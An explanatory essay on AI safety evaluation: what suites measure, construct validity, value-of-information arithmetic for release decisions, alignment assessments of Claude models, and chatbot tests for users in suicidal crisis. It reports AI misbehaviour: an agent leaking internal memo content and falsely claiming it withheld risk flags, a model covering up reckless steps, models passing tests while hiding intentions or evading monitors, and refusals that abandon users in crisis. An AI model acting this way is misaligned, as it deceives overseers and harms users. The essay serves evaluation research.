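# Which measurements count as safety-relevant in AI evaluation

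## What AI safety evaluations measure and what "safety-relevant" can mean

An AI safety evaluation is a test or study of whether an AI model, or a product built on one, could cause harm or help somebody cause it. Model developers, government institutes and independent testers run these evaluations. The results help people decide whether to release a model, what safeguards to put around it and which model to buy. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook *AI Measurement Science* observes in its preface that such decisions rest on measurements whose quality people rarely examine.

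Evaluators usually rely on an evaluation suite, which is a collection of tests and measurements. Many of the tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so anyone can use them to compare models. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) likens a benchmark to a measuring tape. Before standard units, a builder abroad could not safely copy a bridge whose plans gave its beams in royal cubits. The paper adds that benchmarks also steer research, because whoever writes one declares what is worth measuring. People who assemble a safety suite make the same kind of decision, and they have many options because "safety" can mean many things.

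### What a suite contains

Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* entry describes a refusal test made up of 400 requests for help with something harmful, such as cybercrime or misinformation. A classifier (a second program that sorts text into categories) marks each of the model's replies safe or unsafe. In this version the tester sends the requests plainly, while the original HarmBench applied 16 attack methods to them and used a different judge. Two figures published under the HarmBench name can therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the model.

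A model that refused everything would get full marks on such a test, so evaluators also test whether models answer harmless requests. The 450 prompts in Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* entry mix dangerous requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a "Safety Index" to measure the balance between refusing dangerous requests and answering harmless ones. It combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, which tests whether models still refuse when prompts use common tricks.

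A dangerous-capability test measures what a model is able to do, and a high score is a sign of danger. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of testing whether a chatbot can correctly explain what makes a pathogen virulent, or set out the steps of particular virology experiments. Testers give the model extra tools or further training to find out what a determined user could get out of it. *Evaluated Properties*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), describes the aim as an upper bound on risk. Testers seldom achieve this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the worst behaviour an assessment finds is typically only a lower bound on the worst the model could do, and that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful ability.

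An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps using software tools such as a browser or an email account, and testers evaluate it by watching what it does. *It did the job perfectly and leaked anyway*, a newsletter from the vendor TinyFish, recounts an example from a study by two government safety institutes. The agent had to write and publish an article. It took extra detail from an internal memo it could access, so the article was accurate and complete but contained internal material. A tester who checked only whether the article had appeared and read well would have passed that run. In another run, the model wrote in its reasoning trace that internal risk flags must not reach the customer, but it sent them anyway and then reported that it had withheld them. Testers therefore have to inspect the actions themselves rather than rely on the model's account of them.

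Scoring only harm would also be a mistake, because an agent too primitive to do anything of consequence would rank among the safest. The Center for AI Safety's *ML Safety Newsletter 15* gives this as the reason a similar test also scores whether the agent finishes its task.

Tests of safeguards examine the defences around a model. The tester acts as an attacker and tries jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or disguising a request so that the model answers what it should refuse. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a comparison of four leading models using this kind of test. The same search found attacks that got two of the models to answer whole categories of dangerous requests, but found no such attacks on the other two. Grey and Segerie describe a related test, the control evaluation, in which the model itself is the adversary and the tester checks whether monitoring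 and access limits still hold.

Studies with human users measure uplift, the difference in performance between a group that attempts a task with a model's help and a group that attempts it without. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) uses the term harmful capability uplift for the extra capacity to cause harm that a person gains by using a frontier model. Differences between participants can make uplift hard to measure. CSET cites a RAND study on planning biological attacks, published in January 2024, long before today's models, which found that differences in participants' expertise were more likely to affect their success than access to a language model was. The inventiveness of their scenarios also mattered, but the scoring scheme did not capture it.

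### The vocabulary

Capability is what a model can do when it tries or is made to try. Propensity is what it tends to do in a given kind of situation. Capability is no guide to propensity, just as a car's top speed is no guide to how fast its owner drives. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations*, a draft from early 2024, describes a propensity test as measuring which kinds of behaviour a model prioritises over others, so the test must give the model a real choice. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag et al.) gives models simulated access to powerful tools, applies pressure such as scarce resources or the prospect of more autonomy, and records which tool they pick. Models frequently picked the high-risk tool although they could not carry out such actions unaided, so a bad propensity can appear before the matching capability does.

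*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) combines this distinction with a second one, between assessing a model's behaviour and assessing the internal processes that produce it. Together, the two distinctions give four kinds of assessment. The examples above are all behavioural.

A hazard is a state of affairs that can lead to harm, as a wet floor can lead to a broken hip. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) takes this distinction from system-safety engineering and defines harm as "adverse lived experiences" that result from a system's deployment and operation in the world. Hardly anything in an evaluation suite measures harm in this sense. A model that writes convincing fraudulent emails on request is a hazard, but money is stolen only if a criminal uses the model, the emails get past spam filters and a victim is deceived. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation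 for Beginners* describes the attacker's route to harm as a ladder. Every attacker starts with some of the rungs, AI supplies more, and others may still be missing. On this view, an evaluator should find out how far the model's performance shortens a credible route to harm, and a score on an isolated task doesn't show this.

When evaluators can't measure a harm directly, they measure a proxy for it. A smoke alarm, for example, detects smoke as a proxy for fire, which usually works, but burnt toast also sets it off. Researchers won't stage a biological attack to test a chatbot, so they instead measure things like planning time in a hypothetical scenario, as CSET notes. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, warns against reading such numbers as amounts of harm, since halving a model's toxicity score doesn't necessarily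 halve the damage.

A test's construct is the property it is supposed to measure, and construct validity is the degree to which the score reflects that property and not something else. If a child takes an arithmetic test in a language she barely reads, her marks will reflect her reading. PropensityBench includes a check for this kind of problem. Scale AI explains that the tool a model should avoid sometimes has a name that signals misuse, such as "use_fake_data", and sometimes a neutral one, such as "use_synthetic_data". If a model avoids the tool under the first name but uses it under the second, its good score under the first name came largely from the warning in the name, and a tester would be wrong to interpret that score as reluctance to fabricate data.

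In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) compare benchmarks to intelligence tests and, for their purposes, treat validity as a feature of the conclusion drawn from a score. The same score can support a modest conclusion but not an ambitious one. Suppose a model refuses 96 per cent of the requests in a test. To conclude that it will refuse about 96 per cent of similar requests, an evaluator must assume that the test items were not used in its training, that they fairly represent those requests, and that there are enough of them. To conclude that the model is unlikely to help a criminal, the evaluator must also assume that criminals phrase their requests this way, give up when refused, and have no other source of help. Freiesleben and Zezulka advise evaluators to write down such assumptions, look for evidence on each, and limit the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

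Precision is how little a result varies when a measurement is repeated, and accuracy is how close the result is to the truth. Bathroom scales that show three kilos too many every morning are precise but inaccurate. Likewise, if the classifier in a refusal test mistakes vague but useful answers for refusals, the score can be 96 per cent every time the test is run and still be wrong. How much this matters depends on what the score is used for. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* describes how Recht and colleagues built a fresh test set in 2019 for ImageNet, a standard benchmark in image recognition. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the models barely changed. The old scores overstated how often a model would be right about new pictures, but they were still a good guide to which model to choose.

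Generality is the range of models, tasks and settings that one measurement has to cover. A clinical thermometer works on nearly any patient with nearly any infection, and for the same reason it is little help in choosing the drug. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* acknowledges the limits of grading chat models in general. It uses artificial single prompts rather than sustained conversations, and covers only the hazards on its list. A good grade indicates lower or similar risk compared with a reference group of today's models, but does not mean that a model is free of risk.

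### Three definitions of a safety measurement

On the broadest definition, a safety measurement is any measurement relevant to preventing harm from AI. Yu and colleagues define AI safety as a whole this broadly, as the effort to prevent or mitigate harms from AI systems.

A second definition counts something as safety-relevant only if evaluators can separate it from general capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) proposed it for research goals in *Safetywashing*, after studying how safety scores correlate with general capability. They wanted to prevent developers from presenting a more capable model as a safer one. Applied to measurements, the definition excludes any score that simply rises with general capability.

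The narrowest definition counts only measurements of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. Sehwag et al. lean this way when they call for a shift from static capability audits to propensity tests before deployment, though their call for a change of emphasis doesn't amount to a definition.

Suppose a suite includes the question "Do antibiotics cure flu?" and a model answers yes. The answer is false, since flu is a virus, and somebody who acts on it may take the wrong medicine. That is enough for the first definition. By the second the item probably goes: a model that has learned more medicine will get it right whether or not anyone worked on safety, and the item could stay only if scores on questions like it turned out to move independently of general ability. The third definition makes everything hang on why the model was wrong. CeSIA notes that truthfulness mixes knowing the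 facts with honestly reporting them, so that a better score may mean only that the model knows more. A tester could pull the two apart by asking twice, once neutrally and once as a user who says he has already bought the pills and wants to hear that they will work. If the model is right the first time and wrong the second, the fault is a propensity. If it is wrong both times, the likelier explanation is ignorance, and a strict reader would throw the item out. (CeSIA itself lists truthfulness as a propensity, so a looser reader could keep it.)

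Each definition also fits some other part of the suite poorly. The third excludes the virology exam because it tests knowledge, yet the Singapore Consensus treats dangerous capabilities as necessary evidence of certain hazards, with propensities bearing on how likely those capabilities are to cause harm. Yu and colleagues compare GPT-5 with the far weaker GPT-2. An evaluator may judge GPT-5 less safe because it can produce harmful outputs, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 cannot. Measuring propensity alone could miss that difference. The second definition also fits the exam poorly, since virology scores are likely to rise with general knowledge. The first includes the exam, along with almost anything else that could lead to harm in some imagined scenario.

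It is more useful to ask whether a different result on each measurement would change what people should believe about harm or what they should do. The relevance of the flu item then depends on how the system will be used. A wrong answer is a reason to delay the launch of a pharmacy's chatbot, but it is almost irrelevant for a tool that only completes computer code.

An evaluation result can have cognitive value, which is how much it improves what is known about a system, and practical value, which is how much it improves a decision about that system. Much good measurement science aims for cognitive value. In Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail*, Koyejo urges the field to move on from whether a model passes a practical test to what underlying capability the test reveals. But a result can add cognitive value without adding practical value. Suppose a developer has resolved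 to put its strictest safeguards on any model that scores above 50 per cent on a virology exam, and its new model scores about 80. Thousands of further questions might fix the score at 81.3 and show in which subfields the model is weak, but the safeguards would be the same. A crude measurement can also have practical value. If three of ten runs of an agent task end with private notes in a customer's inbox, the developer learns little about other agents or other tasks, but can still switch off the agent's access to email immediately.

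## Start from the decision the measurement is to inform

Extra questions on the virology exam were plainly a waste, because the developer had already decided what to do. Such waste is harder to spot when a team collects scores first and asks afterwards what they mean for the release, because by then people tend to have a preferred answer. A team can guard against this by writing down, before testing, who will decide, what the options are, and which result would change the decision.

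*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a worked record of this kind for a firm called RobotCorp. Its entries cover the decision, the decision-maker, the purpose, and whether the firm could reverse a mistake. The paper first framed the decision as whether to deploy a product, then changed it to whether to keep paying for safety controls and evidence, leaving deployment to a later review. The head of product development makes that choice and can restart the safety work if stopping it proves to be a mistake, so fairly rough evidence is enough. Deployment would need better evidence, because a mistake there may reach customers before anyone notices it.

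The options deserve as much care as the decision. Besides fully releasing a model or holding it back, a developer can release it to a few customers, withhold one of its tools, or watch it more closely. A policymaker has other options. Wei (2025), in *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, a talk on work at the think tank RAND, advises testers to ask whether demonstrating a capability would lead policymakers to act, which requires that they care about it and have some means of acting, such as export controls. Wei accepts that this may lead testers to capabilities that are not the most worrying in isolation. This is a drawback, because a hazard is no smaller when governments can't yet act on it.

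A measurement can also inform smaller decisions than whether to release a model. *From More to Better* (2026) argues that every evaluation should have a clear role in decision-making, but that few need to be able to block a launch. A test of one debugging task helps developers fix a weakness in a coding agent. Whether that weakness should also block the launch depends on how often users run into it and how much damage it does.

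### The value of information

*The Value of Information in War* credits the theory of the value of information to Ronald Howard, in 1966, and gives the example of a day with a 10 per cent chance of heavy rain that would ruin a $500 suit. The expected loss is $50, so the suit's owner should buy an umbrella if it costs $20. With a forecast that was never wrong, he would buy one only on the one day in ten when rain was coming, and would spend $2 on average instead of $20. The forecast is therefore worth $18 to him. If he already owned an umbrella and didn't mind carrying it, the same forecast would be worth nothing.

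The value of information is the expected utility of choosing with the result minus the expected utility of choosing without it. Utility is how good an outcome is for the person deciding, and expected utility is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. (Howard gave the theory its name, but the definition is older. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, take it from work that Blackwell published in 1953 and Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961.)

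Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its new model has a serious fault. Releasing a faulty model would cause a loss of 100 units, and releasing a sound one would cause none. Delay would cause a loss of 5 units in either case and give the developer time to remove any fault. Without a test, the expected loss is 10 units from release and 5 from delay, so the developer should delay. The same is true whenever it thinks the chance of a fault is above 5 per cent.

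Suppose the developer can buy a test with a sensitivity of 90 per cent (it flags 90 of every 100 faulty models) and a specificity of 80 per cent (it passes 80 of every 100 sound ones). If 100 of 1,000 models are faulty, the test flags 90 of those and misses 10. It passes 720 of the 900 sound models and wrongly flags 180. Only 10 of the 730 models that pass are faulty, or 1.4 per cent, so the developer can release all 730. A third of the 270 flagged models are faulty, so it should delay all 270. The 10 faulty releases and 270 delays bring the average cost to 2.35 per model. That is 2.65 less than without the test, so the developer should pay at most 2.65 per model for it.

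With a sensitivity of 50 per cent and the same specificity, the picture changes:

| | 90% sensitivity | 50% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Clean results per 1,000 models | 730 | 770 |
| Faulty models among them | 10 | 50 |
| Chance of a fault after a clean result | 1.4% | 6.5% |
| Best choice after a clean result | release | delay |
| Chance of a fault after a flag | 33% | 22% |
| Best choice after a flag | delay | delay |
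| Expected cost | 2.35 | 5 |
| Value of the test | 2.65 | 0 |

The weaker test leaves a 6.5 per cent chance of a fault after a clean result. That is still above 5 per cent, so the developer should delay release whatever the test shows, and the test doesn't help with this decision. It can even do harm, because a developer that released after a clean result would have an average loss of 6.15, which is higher than if it had ignored the test.

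The weaker test would help only if it were more likely to catch faults. The developer could make the result more precise by repeating the test until the model's score hardly moved, but the repeats would still miss any fault that none of the questions touch on. At a sensitivity of about 62 per cent, a clean result brings the chance of a fault down to 5 per cent, and above that each further percentage point of sensitivity saves the developer roughly a tenth of a unit.

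The weaker test does have cognitive value, since it moves the developer's estimate of the chance of a fault from 10 per cent to either 6.5 or 22 per cent. To have practical value, it must have at least one possible result that moves the estimate across the threshold at which the best choice changes. That threshold depends on the decision. If delay cost 8 instead of 5, the threshold would be 8 per cent, a clean result from the weaker test would justify release, and the test would be worth 1.16.

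Adding an option can have the same effect. Suppose the developer can release the model to a few customers, which costs 2 in lost business and another 20 if the model is faulty. Without a test, this limited release is now the best choice, with an expected cost of 4. But if the weaker test flags the model, delay is better, so the test is now worth about 0.3.

The value of a test result should be judged by comparing the choice made after seeing it with the choice that would have been made without it, evaluating both in light of the result. Tomasik (2007), in *Expected value of information*, warns that it can mislead to define the value as the change in expected value before and after learning something. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a fault at only 2 per cent. Without a test it would release the model, at an expected loss of 2. It runs the 90 per cent test, gets a flag, revises its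 estimate to about 8 per cent and delays, at a loss of 5. Its expected loss has risen by 3, but the test still helped, because releasing this model would have had an expected loss of about 8.

Here, delay is worthwhile only because the developer can then fix the model. Zhang and Esposito prove this more generally for a firm that has deployed an AI agent. If the firm cannot adjust its repairs to what an evaluation finds, because it has no engineers to spare or has set the repair schedule in advance, the evaluation is worth nothing and the firm loses whatever it paid for it. The evaluation is also worth nothing if repairs are free and the firm can make all of them, since it would make them anyway. Evaluation most obviously helps a firm with two known problems and time to fix only one, because the firm learns which is worse.

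Zhang and Esposito's data come from an agent that interviews job applicants by video. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored its interviews about once a fortnight, while the firm's code records show only three changes to its behaviour in production, on 12 April, 16 July and 29 July. A problem found in early May would have gone unfixed for more than two months, unless somebody fixed it through settings the records did not cover. The findings also became out of date. They estimate that after about five weeks the uncertainty about the agent's reliability was as large as the biggest change made by any update, though they stress that the figure is imprecise. Under their simplified model, an agent that drifts four times as fast needs testing twice as often.

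### What a clean alignment assessment is worth

An alignment assessment looks for signs that a model would act on aims its developer does not want it to have. In July 2026, Alexa Pan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, considered how likely pre-release tests are to detect a misaligned model. That probability is the sensitivity in the worked example, and nobody has a dependable figure for it in alignment. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) calls such evaluations "still nascent" in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, because testers must find out whether a model will misbehave when it has the chance, which is harder than finding out what it can do. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed case. If all four models were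 honest, the test would give that result whether it catches nearly all saboteurs or hardly any.

The clearest public argument over sensitivity concerns Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. In February 2026 Anthropic reported on the risk that the model would commit sabotage, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe is very low but not negligible. Its main disagreement is over the sensitivity of the alignment assessment. The model may have recognised some tests as tests, and METR knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested that it might have missed more. METR marked itself "uncertain" on Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the assessment.

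METR also complains that Anthropic never says, even roughly, how much or what kind of misbehaviour would be incompatible with its claim that the model has no dangerous goals. METR rates this a minor issue, but it seems more serious than that, because without such a threshold it is hard to know what finding would have stopped the release. METR adds that it would be less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That evidence is useful, but it came too late to inform the release. It could only help decide whether to keep the model available and how far to trust the next one.

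In the worked example, sensitivity is a fixed property of the test, but a strategic model could lower it. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes a game in which an evaluator tests one copy of a model, sees whether it complies, and then decides whether to deploy. A misaligned model gains only if it is deployed and then does what it prefers. If it can tell the test from deployment, it will comply in the test and defect afterwards, and the evaluator learns nothing however many questions it asks. If it can't, it has to behave the same way in both, so the test can catch it.

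Anthropic makes its side of the argument most fully in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. It gives three possible explanations for an assessment that finds no hidden bad tendencies: the model has none, the model concealed them, or the assessment never created the conditions that bring them out. Anthropic thinks concealment is unlikely because the model did poorly on separate tests of keeping secrets and acting covertly. It relies on records of its own staff using the model for real work to argue against the third explanation, since that work probably included the kinds of opportunity it worries about. It concedes that these records could miss tendencies with rare triggers. Anthropic has also run four exercises to test whether its audits catch models with deliberately planted faults, and in the most recent one the audit missed the faulty model. It concludes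 with "moderate confidence" that Mythos Preview has no unknown tendencies that would add to the risk.

Anthropic does not rest its case on the assessment alone. A model causes harm only if it attempts something harmful and succeeds, so the company judges its monitoring and security separately. The worked example shows that this reply is stronger than it may look. Suppose monitoring would halve the damage from a faulty model, from 100 to 50. The developer should then release whenever the chance of a fault is below 10 per cent. A clean result from the 50 per cent test leaves a 6.5 per cent chance, which is low enough, so the test is now worth 1.35, whereas without monitoring it was worth nothing. But the developer then needs good evidence that the monitoring works.

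Anthropic also starts from a "moderately strong" belief that its training would not produce a model with coherent bad goals. A developer that considered such goals improbable enough would release the model without testing it, so a clean result would not change its decision. For that developer, the assessment is worth doing only if a bad result would lead to a delay, a restriction or a repair. The Mythos assessment found that early versions of the model sometimes took reckless steps to finish a difficult task and, in rare cases, seemed to cover them up. Such findings can guide repairs even if they would never have stopped a release, but the developer should still say what would stop one. The update's section on observations that could change the assessment says that many findings could make key parts of it inapplicable to a near-future model, but doesn't list any.

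### How a test loses its practical value

A test can stop informing a decision even if nobody changes the test. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, written around the beginning of 2025, describes the usual argument at the time for releasing a model: if it can't do dangerous things, it must be safe. By that argument, a model that failed a biology quiz could hardly help anyone build a weapon. The quiz was useful as long as models failed it, because a low score supported release and a high score would have called for something more.

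Models' scores on science benchmarks then rose. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions designed to be hard to answer with a search engine, came out in 2023, and models matched human experts on it within a year. Lab-Bench, a biology benchmark, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75 per cent on the benchmark's questions about correcting laboratory instructions, compared with about 79 per cent for human experts with internet access. Researchers call a test saturated when models score close to the maximum.

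In the worked example, a saturated test would flag every strong model, harmless or dangerous. Its sensitivity would be 100 per cent and its specificity zero, so a flag would leave the chance of a fault unchanged at 10 per cent, even if the score were as precise as ever. A high score only removes the old reason for thinking a model safe; as Transformer points out, it doesn't prove that the model is dangerous.

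Developers then argued instead that safeguards would keep a capable model from causing harm. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted in the same article that arguments that a model is unable to cause harm would fail within a year, and for biology he was about right. According to AI Governance Tracker's summary (2026) of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released models in 2025 although they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, and strengthened their safeguards as a precaution. Once a developer has decided to apply safeguards, it needs to know whether they work, and refusal tests and control evaluations examine this.

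Anthropic's case for Mythos Preview still relies partly on an argument from inability, namely that the model is bad at hiding things. This argument could stop being useful, as the biology quiz did. Anthropic reports that the model sometimes completed a secret side task undetected even while writing out long chains of reasoning. None of its earlier models had managed this, though such successes were still rare.

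Something similar is happening with tests of how far AI can automate research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated R&D was very low. Benzinga (2026) reports that by August Anthropic said its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to saturate, and that it was less confident that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. When tests saturate, developers rely on judgement instead. For Opus 4.6, METR objected that the main evidence for a limit on the model's ability to work autonomously was a small survey of Anthropic's employees.

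### Purposes and the costs of error

Philosophers of science have debated a similar question about scientific models, such as those of the climate or the economy. One view is that scientists should judge a model by how accurately it represents the world. Parker, in *Model Evaluation*, defends the alternative, that they should judge it by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose. Parker (2017), in *Let’s not confirm (or falsify) our models*, adds that evaluation tests a hypothesis about the model, for instance that it is adequate for predicting rainfall in one region, and does not confirm the model itself.

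*When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* gives an example from climate science. Some models in a recent international collection would have raised estimates of future warming well above those from decades of earlier work. After further checks, scientists gave some of them less weight or left them out when estimating warming, but not when estimating certain other variables. Similarly, we can't usefully say whether an AI benchmark is good without saying what it is for.

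Philip Kitcher's *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) argues that science looks for significant truths. Accuracy is not enough, because there are endless truths that nobody has any reason to collect, such as the number of commas in last year's newspapers. For Kitcher, significance depends on the questions people have, and these can come from curiosity as well as practical needs, so his account also leaves room for cognitive value.

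Even when the question is clear, someone has to decide how much evidence is enough. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject anything, because they can report a probability and let others weigh the consequences of a mistake. Heather Douglas showed in 2000 that this only partly works, because scientists also make judgments that affect the probability they report. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer, researchers first had to classify borderline slides of rat liver, and their choices made the results more likely to overstate or understate the cancer risk. A tester makes the same kind of choice when setting a grader to count a vague but useful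 answer as a refusal.

A decision record should state whose losses it counts, because this can change the decision. Suppose that in the worked example the developer bears only 20 of the 100 lost when a model is faulty, and the public bears the rest. Counting only its own losses, the developer should now release without any test, and would delay only if it put the chance of a fault above 25 per cent. A flag from the 50 per cent test puts that chance at only 22 per cent, so the developer would release anyway. That test is therefore worthless to the developer, which would release whatever the result, and to the public, for whom no result would justify release.

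### Measurements without a present decision

Strictly applying the rule of starting from a decision would have excluded evidence that later proved useful. METR had for some time been estimating the time horizons of Claude models, meaning roughly how long a task each can complete. It did not collect these estimates for its review of Opus 4.6, but they contributed, with some private information from Anthropic, to its judgement that Opus 4.6 differed too much from Opus 4.5 for the older model's good behaviour to be strongly reassuring. A measurement of general capability thus weakened an argument about alignment, though its designers need not have had that use in mind.

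Trends are another reason to measure without a decision in view. Wei warns of a boiling-frog problem, in which each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, so no single release seems to call for action. Only a series of comparable results shows how much the danger has grown. A series can also help testers judge whether a single result is genuine. When Anthropic considered whether Mythos Preview had deliberately done badly on the secret side tasks, part of its evidence was that the score fitted the pattern from earlier models. Anthropic also called it surprising that the older Opus 4.6 did better than Mythos on two other tests of covert ability, which it could notice only because it had the older scores.

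Forecasts matter because some responses are slow. If a safeguard takes a year to build, developers need to know at least a year before release that they will need it. Explanations help people judge how far a result generalises. METR was somewhat unsure that Anthropic's assessment was comprehensive because nobody had worked out why the known misbehaviour happened. If the cause were one badly designed training task, the developer could fix that task, but a general tendency to cut corners would probably also appear in situations that no one had tested.

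Wallis (2026) raises a philosophical version of this objection in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, using a case from research on microbes to argue that adequacy for purpose can be a poor tool for evaluating data when different people produce and use the data. This is often true of public benchmarks. Their makers can't check the scores against decisions they don't know about, but they can publish the conditions of each test and keep the models' full answers so that later users can check.

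One can also roughly include future decisions in the value of information by multiplying what a result would be worth to each possible decision by the chance that the decision arises, then adding up the products. But nearly any measurement might be useful to somebody one day, and *From More to Better* points out that each new evaluation makes the whole set harder to interpret. It helps to ask what would be lost by waiting. Nobody can go back and record how people worked before they had a model, or test a model that its developer has since deleted, so a measurement of either kind is worth making now if it takes little effort. A more exact score on a public benchmark can usually wait until someone needs it.

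## Working from a harm to something that can be measured

Once a team has written down its decision, it still has to choose what to measure. A team deciding whether to release a new version of a consumer chatbot has hundreds of public tests to pick from, and most of them have something to do with safety. It can narrow the choice by starting from one particular harm and working back to something it can observe:

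1. Name the harm and the people who suffer it.
2. Trace the route from the system to the harm, link by link.
3. Mark the links that somebody can observe.
4. Pick one of those links and define the construct there.
5. Choose a measure of that construct.
6. Write down what the measure cannot show.

*Measuring What Matters* notes that convenience, precedent and the available tools often drive the choice of measures. These can lead evaluators to begin at step five, with a ready-made benchmark.

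### Hazard analysis

The early steps adapt hazard analysis, a method from system-safety engineering. For example, the temperature of a hospital vaccine fridge is an attribute, meaning a property somebody can observe. The rule that it must stay between 2 and 8 degrees is a criterion. A fridge at 12 degrees is a hazard because the attribute is outside its safe range. Harm follows if a child gets a spoiled vaccine and later catches measles.

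*Measuring What Matters* draws on the work of the engineer Nancy Leveson, who treats safety as a property of the whole system that depends on how its parts and the people around them interact. For example, a vaccine fridge may have an accurate thermometer and an alarm that sounds at 9 degrees as designed, but the vaccines can still spoil if the alarm sounds in an office that is empty at night. In the *STPA Handbook* (2018), Leveson and John Thomas have analysts list the actions by which one part of a system controls another, then consider how each could lead to a hazard. An action could be missing when it is needed, taken when it does damage, taken at the wrong time, stopped too soon, or continued too long.

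A tester can use the same list for a chatbot. Suppose the action is pointing a distressed user towards human help. The chatbot may never do this, or do it only after the user has got steadily worse over a long conversation. It may repeat a helpline number to somebody who has just said that the helpline didn't answer. Or it may give the number once and then go back to chatting about films, which a tester would miss by reading only the first reply.

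### A user in a suicidal crisis

Here the harm is that a person is injured or dies, and those who suffer are the user and the people close to them. The route might look like this:

| Link in the route | What a tester can observe |
|---|---|
| A person in crisis turns to the chatbot | How often real conversations contain signs of risk |
| The person reveals the danger, openly or by hints | The messages |
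| The model notices, or fails to, and replies | The whole reply |
| The person reacts | Later messages, if there are any |
| The person finds help or comes to harm | Almost nothing |

The developer can see and change the model's reply, so the reply is the natural thing to measure. A suitable construct is how much the reply raises or lowers the likelihood of harm. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) similarly defines a safety evaluation as one that measures a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm and how severe that harm would be. This definition also covers people who mean no harm, such as someone who asks for the right dose of a drug and could be hurt by a wrong answer.

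The refusal rate, the share of requests that a model declines, is a measure many testers would choose, but it can rank the less safe of two chatbots higher. Suppose two chatbots each receive 100 messages from people who say they want to die. One replies every time that it can't discuss the subject. The other responds to what the person has said, gives no information about methods, asks whether they are safe now, offers a crisis line number and keeps talking. The first has a refusal rate of 100 per cent and the second has a rate of zero, so the first is rated safer, although it left 100 people without support. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes Anthropic's post: "When a user is in crisis, simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure."

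The refusal rate works best when a good reply only has to withhold something. A good reply to someone in crisis has to do more. A model that gives details of a method has failed whatever else it writes, so testers should check for that, but separately from whether the model continued the conversation. Anthropic takes a similar view of biology and cybersecurity. Ryan reports that it wants models to help with legitimate requests in those fields while withholding operational details, and that it says a flat refusal is rarely the right response.

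Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, guidance for a $5 million grant programme, tells researchers to measure both harmful compliance and overrefusal, such as turning away a helpline volunteer who asks about warning signs. *Protecting well being of users* reports Anthropic's own tests for both, which sort requests about suicide and self-harm into clearly concerning, harmless and ambiguous ones. Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6 to 99.3 per cent of the clearly concerning requests and refused at most 0.075 per cent of the harmless ones.

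The three models score within a percentage point of one another, so these figures are of little use for choosing between them. Anthropic's own guidance lists this kind of saturation as a common fault. Each request was also a single message.

### Expert ratings over several turns

People in a crisis may not reveal the danger in one message. A user might start with exam stress, mention a few messages later that she has stopped sleeping, and then ask who would take her dog. No single message is alarming, and a model can answer each one pleasantly but miss the danger. Ryan quotes Anthropic's warning, made about people who extract harmful information step by step, that a model may handle the first message well but respond badly by the fifth. In its wellbeing guidance, Anthropic asks for conversations in which the risk rises or the context shifts.

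Clinicians can judge such a conversation as a whole. mpathic's *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots* (2026) announces a benchmark, mPACT, that relies on clinicians' judgement of how models recognise and respond to risk. In conversations about suicide, leading models generally avoided harmful replies but were less consistent at giving the support a clinician would expect. GPT-5.2 was notably good at avoiding harm, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest combined score for safety and clinical helpfulness, so a buyer's choice between them could depend on whether the measure is harm avoidance alone or includes helpfulness. All the models did worse on eating disorders, where the cues are subtler. mpathic works for AI developers and has a commercial interest in showing that they need clinicians, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

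Longer simulated conversations have also revealed a failure that blunt requests would miss. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before* describes a study by Transluce, an AI oversight non-profit, that simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model variants. The chatbots almost never encouraged suicide explicitly, but they often went along with requests for stories or role-play about the user's own death, as if these were ordinary writing tasks. A tester who had defined the construct as "does not encourage suicide" would have recorded a near-perfect result.

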